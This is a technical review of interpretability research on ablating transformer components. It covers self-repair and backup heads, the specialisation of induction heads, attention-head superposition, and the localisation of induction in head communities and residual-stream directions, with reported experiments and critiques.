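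"The Hydra Effect" compared two quantities for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all the later layers recompute. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output.

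When attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual to the right answer. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

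The two changes have different implications for attribution, which a toy model makes clear. Let a part write x = u, and let the output be

y = x + f

where f is what a later part adds. Under erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is present. Under repair, f is 0 while x is intact and u once x is gone, so y is always u. Ablating x changes nothing in either case. Under repair, the ablation conceals a real contribution. Under erasure, the later part was cancelling x all along, so the ablation correctly shows a net contribution of zero, and it is the direct effect that misleads.

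### Normalisation and neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single heads and on ordinary text. Their measure is

compensation = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Compensation has been found for many later-layer heads in several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a helpful head made the right token more likely.

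Part of the effect involves no other head or neuron at all. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head with a large direct effect usually writes in a direction the stream already points in, so removing it shortens the stream, and the division then enlarges whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda derive, for a head with nothing but this division after it,

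change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S′ is the value after the ablation. Take an original logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change of scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

For one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tested tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This is further evidence that zero is an unnatural value. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of the compensation, not of the direct effect.

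Another part of the compensation comes from anti-erasure neurons. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x, not x. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama 7B, where a layer has 11,008 neurons, the most compensating neuron offset at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

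Attention heads can also compensate for a removed component. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of a token that appeared earlier in the text if the model is already predicting it. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head lowers the logit of "love", which the model would otherwise favour. On indirect object identification, two such negative heads normally suppress the correct name. Removing the name mover heads weakens the prediction of that name, so the negative heads suppress it less. This accounts for 39% of the compensation on the task.

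The backup heads instead attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and more to it when they haven't. McDougall and colleagues removed from the name movers' output the direction that raises the copied name's logit. They had expected the backups to use this direction to detect the copied name, but most of the backups changed very little, so something else in the output must control them.

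### Ranking the heads again after a removal

A fully dormant backup has no effect when a researcher removes it from the intact model, so on that test it looks like an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, test each head twice. Given a set S of primary heads, they score every other head u by

score(u) = size of u's effect once S is gone − size of u's effect in the intact model

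The effect of u is the change in all the logits when u is removed. Its size is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A spare copy gets a high score because its effect grows from almost nothing when the others are removed. Heads whose effects simply add get a score of zero, however important they are, because each head's effect on the logits is the same with or without the others.

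Gong and colleagues tried to identify the eight known backups for GPT-2 small's three name mover heads among the model's other 141 heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random backup above a random other head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model gave 0.60, and the best gradient method gave 0.67. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each one after the name movers were removed gave 0.76, and ranking by the difference between the two effects gave 0.94. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that were at similar depth and did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

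The joint ablations show how much the single effects had concealed. The intact model's lead for the right name was 2.57 in this experiment.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing both groups of heads together reduces performance by twice the sum of the reductions from removing each group alone, because each group compensates when the other is removed. Their effects look additive when the groups are tested separately, so a list of heads made by removing one group at a time would miss this interaction.

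Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups had changed their output or were simply running in parallel. They removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups must have been responding to the removal. Freezing the eight heads that the new score ranked highest lowered the lead by 0.90. In a separate run with the normalisation scale fixed, the AUC rose to 0.98, so rescaling can't explain the ranking.

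The AUC of 0.94 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their effect after the same removal, which favours any score based on that removal. Only four of the eight backups are among the top eight heads. Ranking heads without ablation, only by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers, gave an AUC of 0.93. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from their own ranking, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. The leads differed by 0.99 on average, not much less than the 1.24 for eight random heads. The freezing test is better evidence than the AUC because it doesn't depend on the earlier labels.

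### Opposition already present in the intact model

Comparing a model before and after removing its primary heads can't show whether a backup switches on when they fail or was responding to them all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varies a unit's signal gradually instead of deleting it, and argues that the backup was responding all along.

Their main task is to judge statements true or false. Each statement x has a partner x′ that differs in one detail and has the opposite answer. Write a and a′ for a unit's activation on the two, and m for the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation to

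m + λ(a − a′)/2

and call λ the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Any ordinary ablation then also has a dose, often an unusual one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, well past the value for "false". Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was supposed to remove.

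In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose of these core neurons and measured how much various later units contributed to the right answer. If a later unit switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay level at first and then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

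contribution = c + γλ

where c and γ are fixed for the unit. For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, on true statements, c is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. It contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core's signal is gone and +0.40 when that signal is reversed. A researcher who only deleted the core would see a gain of 0.73 and call it repair, but the neuron had been opposing the core from the start.

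Of the 81 later units the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 the slope was negative, as for this neuron. The lines also predicted measurements at two intermediate doses that weren't used in the fit, but Ahmad and colleagues report that interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better. The data therefore show a smooth response with some curvature. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

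They repeated the experiment on indirect object identification with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested fitted the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, while the other six slopes added up to only −0.36. The account is therefore convincing for suppression that weakens when the core is removed, which McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda had also found in MLP blocks.

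It is less convincing for the backup heads. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Such a head can still favour the right answer in the intact model, because c can be large and positive. A backup head that attends less to names already copied would have a negative slope, but it would still be compensating in the ordinary sense, since its output changes to offset a loss.

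The two 2026 studies also report different results for one backup, head 10.6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant head that becomes active, with its direct contribution rising from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found that its contribution barely changed. The dose is a likelier reason for the difference than the additional name mover that Gong and colleagues removed, which is in the same layer as 10.6 and so can't affect its input. The dose only changes which of the two names the core favours, so a backup that responded to whether any name had been copied would barely change with it. That would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name's own direction has little effect on the backups.

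### Which test separates which cause

The following table assumes that a researcher has removed one unit, suspects a second of covering for it, and measures everything in logits.

| Test | The units only add | Spare copy | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both and compare with the sum of single losses | Equal | Larger | Larger |
| Compare the second unit's output before and after the removal | Same | Same | Different |
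| After the removal, freeze the second unit at its intact output | No further loss | No further loss | Further loss |

Joint ablation thus identifies heads whose effects simply add, and freezing then distinguishes a spare copy from compensation. Erasing neurons belong in the last column, because a frozen one keeps subtracting from a logit that has already fallen. The normalisation scale should also be frozen, because rescaling alone can make heads whose effects simply add look as if they interact. Varying the strength of the ablation shows only whether a compensating unit responds in proportion to the missing signal or once the loss passes some threshold.

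Keeping one head and removing the rest, as Singh and colleagues did, shows that the head is sufficient but leaves all three explanations open.

### How much of this evidence concerns induction

The experiments above mostly concern names, facts and true-or-false verdicts rather than induction. The name-copying circuit does contain induction heads, but they don't copy the answer. Wang and colleagues found that these heads, together with heads that detect repeated tokens, mainly send later heads the position where the repeated name first occurred. Replacing their output with output from a sentence that had other names in the same positions made almost no difference.

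Rushing and Nanda remark that models don't seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads and previous-token heads. They call this anecdotal, and suggest that models may use dedicated heads for such basic work on every text. If they are right, the small effects of removing single induction heads come from addition or spare copies.

Using repeated random tokens in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed a set of induction heads, then froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it compensated. Their score had an average rank correlation of 0.19 with the measured compensation. This is the most direct evidence in this report on compensation in induction, but the correlation is weak and doesn't show how much of the loss the other heads made up.

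The second test covered eight other models. Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more, chosen by various methods. They divided the resulting drop in log-probability by the drop from removing the same four heads and ten random ones. In the last column of the table, the ten additional heads are the ones with the next-highest induction scores.

| Model | Ten heads by conditional co-ablation | Ten heads by single ablation | Next ten induction heads |
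|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

In every model, heads other than the four strongest carry out a good deal of the induction. But plain single ablation found a more damaging set than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models, so many of these additional heads already had visible effects in the intact model. Even the striking result for Qwen doesn't depend on removing the first four heads before scoring the rest, since two gradient methods that used only the intact model scored 22.36.

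These losses are measured in log-probability, so even if the heads' contributions to the logits simply add up, removing further heads would do more damage once removing the first four had eliminated most of the correct token's lead. Repeating the test in logits, and freezing the ten heads instead of removing them, would show whether any of the extra loss comes from compensation.

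## Whether the many induction heads do the same job

If a model's induction heads all do the same job, any text with repetition can be used to test them, and ablating them all should remove the behaviour. If they specialise, the model relies on different heads for different kinds of text. A head that looks redundant on repeated random tokens may then be essential on ordinary prose, and ablating it on one dataset can't show this.

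Some induction heads start out as copies of other heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* traces heads through the training of models that start shallow and grow by periodically duplicating a block of layers, including its weights. Most of the strong induction heads in the finished model descend from heads that already did induction at an early stage. Most language models train at full depth from the start, so their induction heads don't begin as copies of one another.

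### Short and long matches

In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small's attention layers, using the vector that joins the heads' outputs before the output matrix. Each feature's direction d therefore splits into 12 pieces, one per head, and

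share of head k = |d_k| / (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d₁₂|)

estimates how much of the feature each head writes.

Layer 5 contains two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features with the largest shares for each head. Many of the ten for 5.1 respond when at least two tokens match, as in "ABC … AB", where C is the expected next token. The researchers guessed that 5.1 specialises in long matches and that 5.5 mostly handles short ones.

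They then tested this without the autoencoder. On random tokens, head 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token to be copied when the match was one token long, but more than 0.7 when it was longer. Head 5.5 already put 0.7 there with a one-token match. They also took long matches from real text and replaced one token so that only a one-token match remained. Head 5.1's attention to the token to be copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

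This is convincing evidence that the two heads attend under different conditions, though attention alone doesn't show how much each contributes to the prediction. The division may not be general, since Kissane and colleagues mention earlier work on a two-layer model in which both induction heads handled long matches.

This difference affects the results of the usual tests. When a long random sequence repeats, almost every position has a match of several tokens, so both heads attend to the right place and look redundant. Xu's test on Pythia 410M, described earlier, repeated a single token among random filler. A head like 5.1 would respond only weakly to a one-token match, so the eleven heads found there may be only those that can use one.

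### Fuzzy induction

Other induction heads don't need an identical token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head attends to across ordinary text. The paper reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers do "fuzzy" induction, matching features rather than identical tokens.

One such head is active on poetry. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score into pairs of features, and the pair that contributed most matched an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only its QK circuit, which determines where to attend, is fuzzy.

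Other fuzzy heads match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". The last is similar to the Aunt Sally example.

The standard induction score counts only attention to the token after an identical earlier token, so it largely misses fuzzy heads. Repeated random tokens can't reveal them either, since a random sequence has no rhymes or family relations to match. A researcher could ablate every head with a high score and the fuzzy heads could still predict the right word.

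Luger and colleagues also looked at heads that earlier work had each studied on a single task. One head was known for working out the width of a line of text. On broad data, it also attended between the two tokens of a year ("1" and "776") and between the parts of long words. Another was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. It seems to find, more generally, content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

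They conclude that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Their evidence is a handful of case studies based on attention patterns and feature attributions, not ablations. In a wider survey that points the same way, Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 whose top ten features were all closely related. They ablated one of the others, head 10.2, and found that it had the largest effect of any head in its layer on both copying digits and completing web addresses.

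### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguished heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word. Their prompts repeated a list of random tokens that ended in a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They took one head's output just before the repeated "w" and inserted it into a run on a prompt without the word. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They called such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, which copy only the next token, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on the next token's probability.

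The two rankings overlapped little in each of four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their means. The table shows the pattern in Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
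| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Tasks other than copying English words show that the two groups of heads do different jobs. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it had been asked to repeat. Either group is enough to copy an English word, however, so on that task they form something like an OR gate. A researcher who tested only that task, ablating one group at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither group matters.

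The separation is imperfect. Some heads attended both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and ablating token heads in Pythia 6.9B gave less clear results. The gap between translation and verbatim copying was also smaller for single-token words.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Function-vector heads, which encode the task, are easy to confuse with induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt designed their ablations to separate the two. They gave each head the standard induction score, measured on repeated random tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt of ten worked examples, replaced the head's output with its mean over correct prompts for the same task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

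The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads were around the same percentiles for function-vector score. Ablating heads with high induction scores therefore tends to remove some function-vector heads too.

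Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20% of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with means. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the function-vector scores, with 100 prompts per task and random heads as a control. In this first experiment, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads. They then repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads.

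With exclusion, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as much harm as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating either kind had similar effects. In models with over 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the difference in loss between early and late tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference between the two kinds of head narrowed with model size.

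The result is good evidence that heads which only do literal induction contribute little to learning from examples in these models, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads by where they attend, so the function-vector heads had an advantage on a few-shot test, even with new tasks. Exclusion also leaves the heads that do both jobs intact. If those heads help through induction, that benefit is attributed to function vectors.

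The heads' training histories make this a real possibility. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt think that these heads either switched from induction to a better mechanism or still do induction alongside other work, which would lower their measured induction scores. They favour the first explanation because function-vector heads without high induction scores still mattered when ablated.

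Feucht and colleagues found that in both of their Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. But when they transferred heads' outputs from one translation prompt to another in Llama 2 7B, the concept heads' outputs changed which word the model produced, and the function-vector heads' outputs changed the language.

Ablation gives almost the opposite result for a different kind of learning from context. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict synthetic token sequences by learning their structure from the context. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

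### Attention patterns and causal roles

Most of these studies identify induction heads by where they attend, which doesn't show that a given task depends on them. Xu used mean ablation to test for this dependence on four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The table shows the change in accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points.

| Where the ablated heads attend | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
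|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Token after an earlier match (induction) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| The right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| The repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The group of heads that mattered most was different in each model. In Pythia 1B, the heads that attend to the right name look like the name movers of GPT-2 small, but the model did slightly better without them, by 7 points. Xu suggests that earlier layers have already computed the answer and that these heads only read it. The gain is only about one standard deviation above the average for random heads, so the heads may have no effect.

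Whether the induction heads in Pythia 1B appear important depends on the task. Removing them made almost no difference to indirect object identification or to naming a later year. But it lowered the score by 13.8 points, from a baseline of 49%, on a task in which the model reads where two people live and must name the city of one of them.

Whether a head shows the induction pattern is only loosely connected to its role in the later-year task. Xu took the five heads in Pythia 1B that attend most strongly from the end of the sentence to the digits of the starting year. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 69 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers had no effect. One of the five was an induction head, but it was not the model's strongest induction head.

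Heads that show the expected attention pattern can even interfere with the task. On the city task, ablating the five heads in Pythia 1B that best fitted the pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them alone also raised it. These heads attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text. This is the only clear case of interference among the 12 combinations of task and model. Xu also studied only one trained copy of each model, so the heads involved might differ in another training run.

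### Attention-head superposition

A head may also be the wrong unit for describing these functions. Attention-head superposition is the hypothesis that one attentional function is spread over several heads, and that each of those heads serves several functions. If so, ablating one head would partly remove several functions without completely removing any of them.

Superposition requires both parts of the definition. Two identical induction heads share a function without superposition. A single head can also do several unrelated jobs without it, as Luger and colleagues point out. A head writes many numbers at once, so it can write each job's result in a different direction, which lets later layers separate the results.

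Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced the idea with one-layer toy models. The models learned rules such as "4 follows 1 if 0 came earlier" and "5 follows 2 if 0 came earlier". A head that attends back to 0 copies the same information whether the current token is 1 or 2, so a single head can't implement both rules. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

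Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how two heads can follow many of these rules exactly. One head looks only at the current token and always predicts 4 after 1. If the text contains a 0, the other head attends to it and does nothing. Otherwise, it cancels the first head's prediction. The researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right name for this. Ablating the cancelling head changes nothing on texts that contain a 0, so an experimenter who tested only those texts would wrongly conclude that the head is irrelevant.

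The evidence from real language models is mostly statistical. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could each use a weighted combination of a layer's attention heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They treated this as moderate evidence for superposition.

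In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which writes in a single direction. About a quarter of the small heads did work that the original model spread over several heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", and in Pythia 160M two induction heads in layer 5 split this work almost equally. Other small heads perform induction for last names, for abbreviations or in Italian.

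These results support the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. If two ordinary induction heads both copy any token, they will share the copying of "you" without any superposition. Luger and colleagues also note that methods with one output direction per feature split general copying into many features, even if it is a single behaviour. Restricting features to one head would also hurt accuracy if the heads were duplicates of each other. Jermyn and colleagues found that their induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, so there is little sign that induction is hidden in heads that appear to do something else.

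Two smaller findings suggest that heads can divide a job between them instead of duplicating each other. The six heads that Ye and colleagues found for adding one to a sum each write a different piece of the adjustment, and they implement "add one" only in combination. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the second-layer heads of a small model had the same attention patterns on average but often differed on a given sequence. Artificially sharpening one head's attention while the others were active often made the model worse. Independent copies of a simple matching head probably wouldn't behave like this, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

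As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that superposition occurs but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They wanted an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. Induction is not a promising candidate, since many induction heads can be interpreted on their own. Specialisation explains the existing results on induction at least as well as superposition does.

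### How the test text shapes the circuit

If induction heads are specialists, the choice of text partly determines which "induction circuit" an ablation finds.

| Test text | What it rewards | Heads it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One repeated token among random filler | Matching a single token | Long-match, fuzzy and concept heads |
| A long random sequence, repeated | Literal matches of any length | Fuzzy and concept heads |
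| Ordinary prose | Several routes to the same word | Any group that another can replace |
| Worked examples of a task | Identifying the task | Heads that only copy literally |

If ablating a set of heads eliminates copying on random tokens, that supports a claim about literal copying, but ablating the same heads may have little effect on the model's predictions in a sentence about Aunt Sally. In that sentence, one head could match "Aunt" with an earlier "Aunt", another could match on family relations, and a third could copy the whole name. A researcher could test this by selecting each group of heads using text that isolates its function, then ablating the groups separately and together on the Aunt Sally sentence.

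## Looking for a unit in which induction is compact

There is no obvious reason why training would confine induction to single heads. A mechanism that many heads share could still be compact in another unit, such as a direction in the residual stream, a pair of features or a small part of a weight matrix. Researchers have tried all of these, as well as larger groups of heads.

### Communities of connected heads

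In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang begins with the weights and no chosen behaviour. A part of a model can influence a later one through the residual stream only if it writes in directions that the later one reads. Let W be the matrix through which the first part writes and R the matrix through which the second reads. Their coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer writes, and 1 only if each uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. In between, C² is an average of the squared cosines between the directions written and the directions read, weighted by how strongly each part uses them. If a writer divides its strength equally between two perpendicular directions and the reader uses only one of them, C² is ½. For randomly oriented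 parts, C² averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. In GPT-2 small that is about 0.0013.

For the link between the two heads in the Aunt Sally circuit, W is the previous-token head's OV matrix and R is the induction head's QK matrix. Elhage and colleagues had already used this score on a few pairs of heads, and Richard Wang computed it for every pair of heads, neurons and embeddings. A high value means the weights permit a connection, but the model may not use it on a given text.

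GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and distance, and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. The five strongest induction heads all fell in one community of 30, and they were grouped together in each of ten runs. Head 4.11, the known previous-token head, had the strongest key-side coupling to each of the five. The method found this structure without using any text, so the weights contain much of the induction circuit's wiring.

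Wang then tested this community by ablation. The model read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the copying gain was the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small the losses were 12.61 and 0.21 nats, for a gain of 12.40. Wang replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over all positions and prompts. The table shows the percentage of the gain that each ablation removed.

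| Model | Heads in community | Five strongest induction heads | Community without those five | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
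| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

A figure above 100% means the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one. In the last two models and GPT-2 large, one or two of the five strongest induction heads lay outside the community.

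The results for the two smaller GPT-2 models are good evidence that most of the machinery for copying random tokens is in the community. Xu brought accuracy close to zero in Pythia models by removing only three to eleven heads. But Xu zeroed the heads, and the models' accuracy was under 5% to begin with, so a modest loss of probability could look like total failure.

In Pythia 2.8B, the community is so large that the result barely localises anything. It contains more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so Wang could not draw a layer-matched control without reusing its members. The control shared 222 heads with the community and removed 90.5% of the gain, nearly as much as the community itself. Ablating 443 heads from outside the community removed only 2.9%, so the model can copy without most of the other heads. But ablating any one of many subsets of the community might be enough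 to stop the copying. The GPT-Neo result is even less informative because ablating random heads did so much damage there, and Wang treats that model as a caveat.

Wang attributes the small effect of removing the five heads in GPT-2 medium and large to compensation, but contributions that simply add up could produce the same figures. In GPT-2 medium, removing the heads raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the right token's typical probability fell from about 82% to 54%. This change is substantial, though small compared with a gain of more than 12 nats. Wang didn't freeze the other heads' outputs, which would have tested for compensation.

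A finer breakdown of GPT-2 small gives clearer evidence of redundancy, though not of its cause. Removing only the previous-token head, 4.11, reduced the gain by 1.9%. Removing the community's 24 other heads, while keeping 4.11 and the five induction heads, reduced it by 13.5%. Removing 4.11 and those 24 heads together reduced it by 72.9%. Some of the 24 probably overlap in function with 4.11.

Neurons were an even less compact unit. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they couple to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1% of the gain, and ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers.

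### Two directions of the residual stream

Wang's second candidate is much smaller. Wang looked for directions of the stream that the heads share, rather than for connected heads. For a direction v and a matrix X through which a head reads or writes, the squared coupling is ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖². Wang summed this over the embeddings and every head's query, key, value and output matrices, and took the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals. Wang then kept the two whose coupling to position was strongest relative to their coupling to token identity, reasoning that induction is largely a matter of position.

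GPT-2's weights include a vector for each position, so the method needs no text to find the positional directions. Pythia models encode relative position inside the attention computation and have no such vectors, so Wang estimated the directions from average mid-layer activations on 32 random sequences.

To delete the plane, Wang replaced the stream x with

x − VVᵀx

at the input of every layer and again before the logits, where the two columns of V are the chosen directions. Wang did the same with four other kinds of plane for comparison. The deletions removed these percentages of the copying gain:

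| Model | Chosen plane | Directions of greatest variation | Two largest coordinates | Main positional directions | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 31.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5 | 88.5 | 71.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8 | 86.6 | −19.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8 | 42.0 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9 | 78.0 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 0.2 |
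| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5 | 84.5 | 36.5 | 68.1 | 0.2 |

They also raised the loss on ordinary text, by these amounts in nats:

| Model | Chosen plane | Directions of greatest variation | Two largest coordinates | Main positional directions | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
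| Pythia 160M | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

Deleting the chosen plane removed 82 to 96% of the gain in all six models, although the plane spans only 2 of the 4,096 dimensions in Pythia 6.9B. Wang excluded GPT-Neo because deleting random planes removed 60 to 98% of its gain. The positional criterion also mattered, since deleting the two most widely shared directions in Pythia 160M, regardless of their coupling to position, removed only 46% of the gain.

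In the Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats, which divides the typical probability of the right token by several thousand. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so these models had lost most of their ability to predict any text. It would be surprising if induction had survived. Losing induction alone would raise the loss on ordinary text, which contains some repetition, but not by this much.

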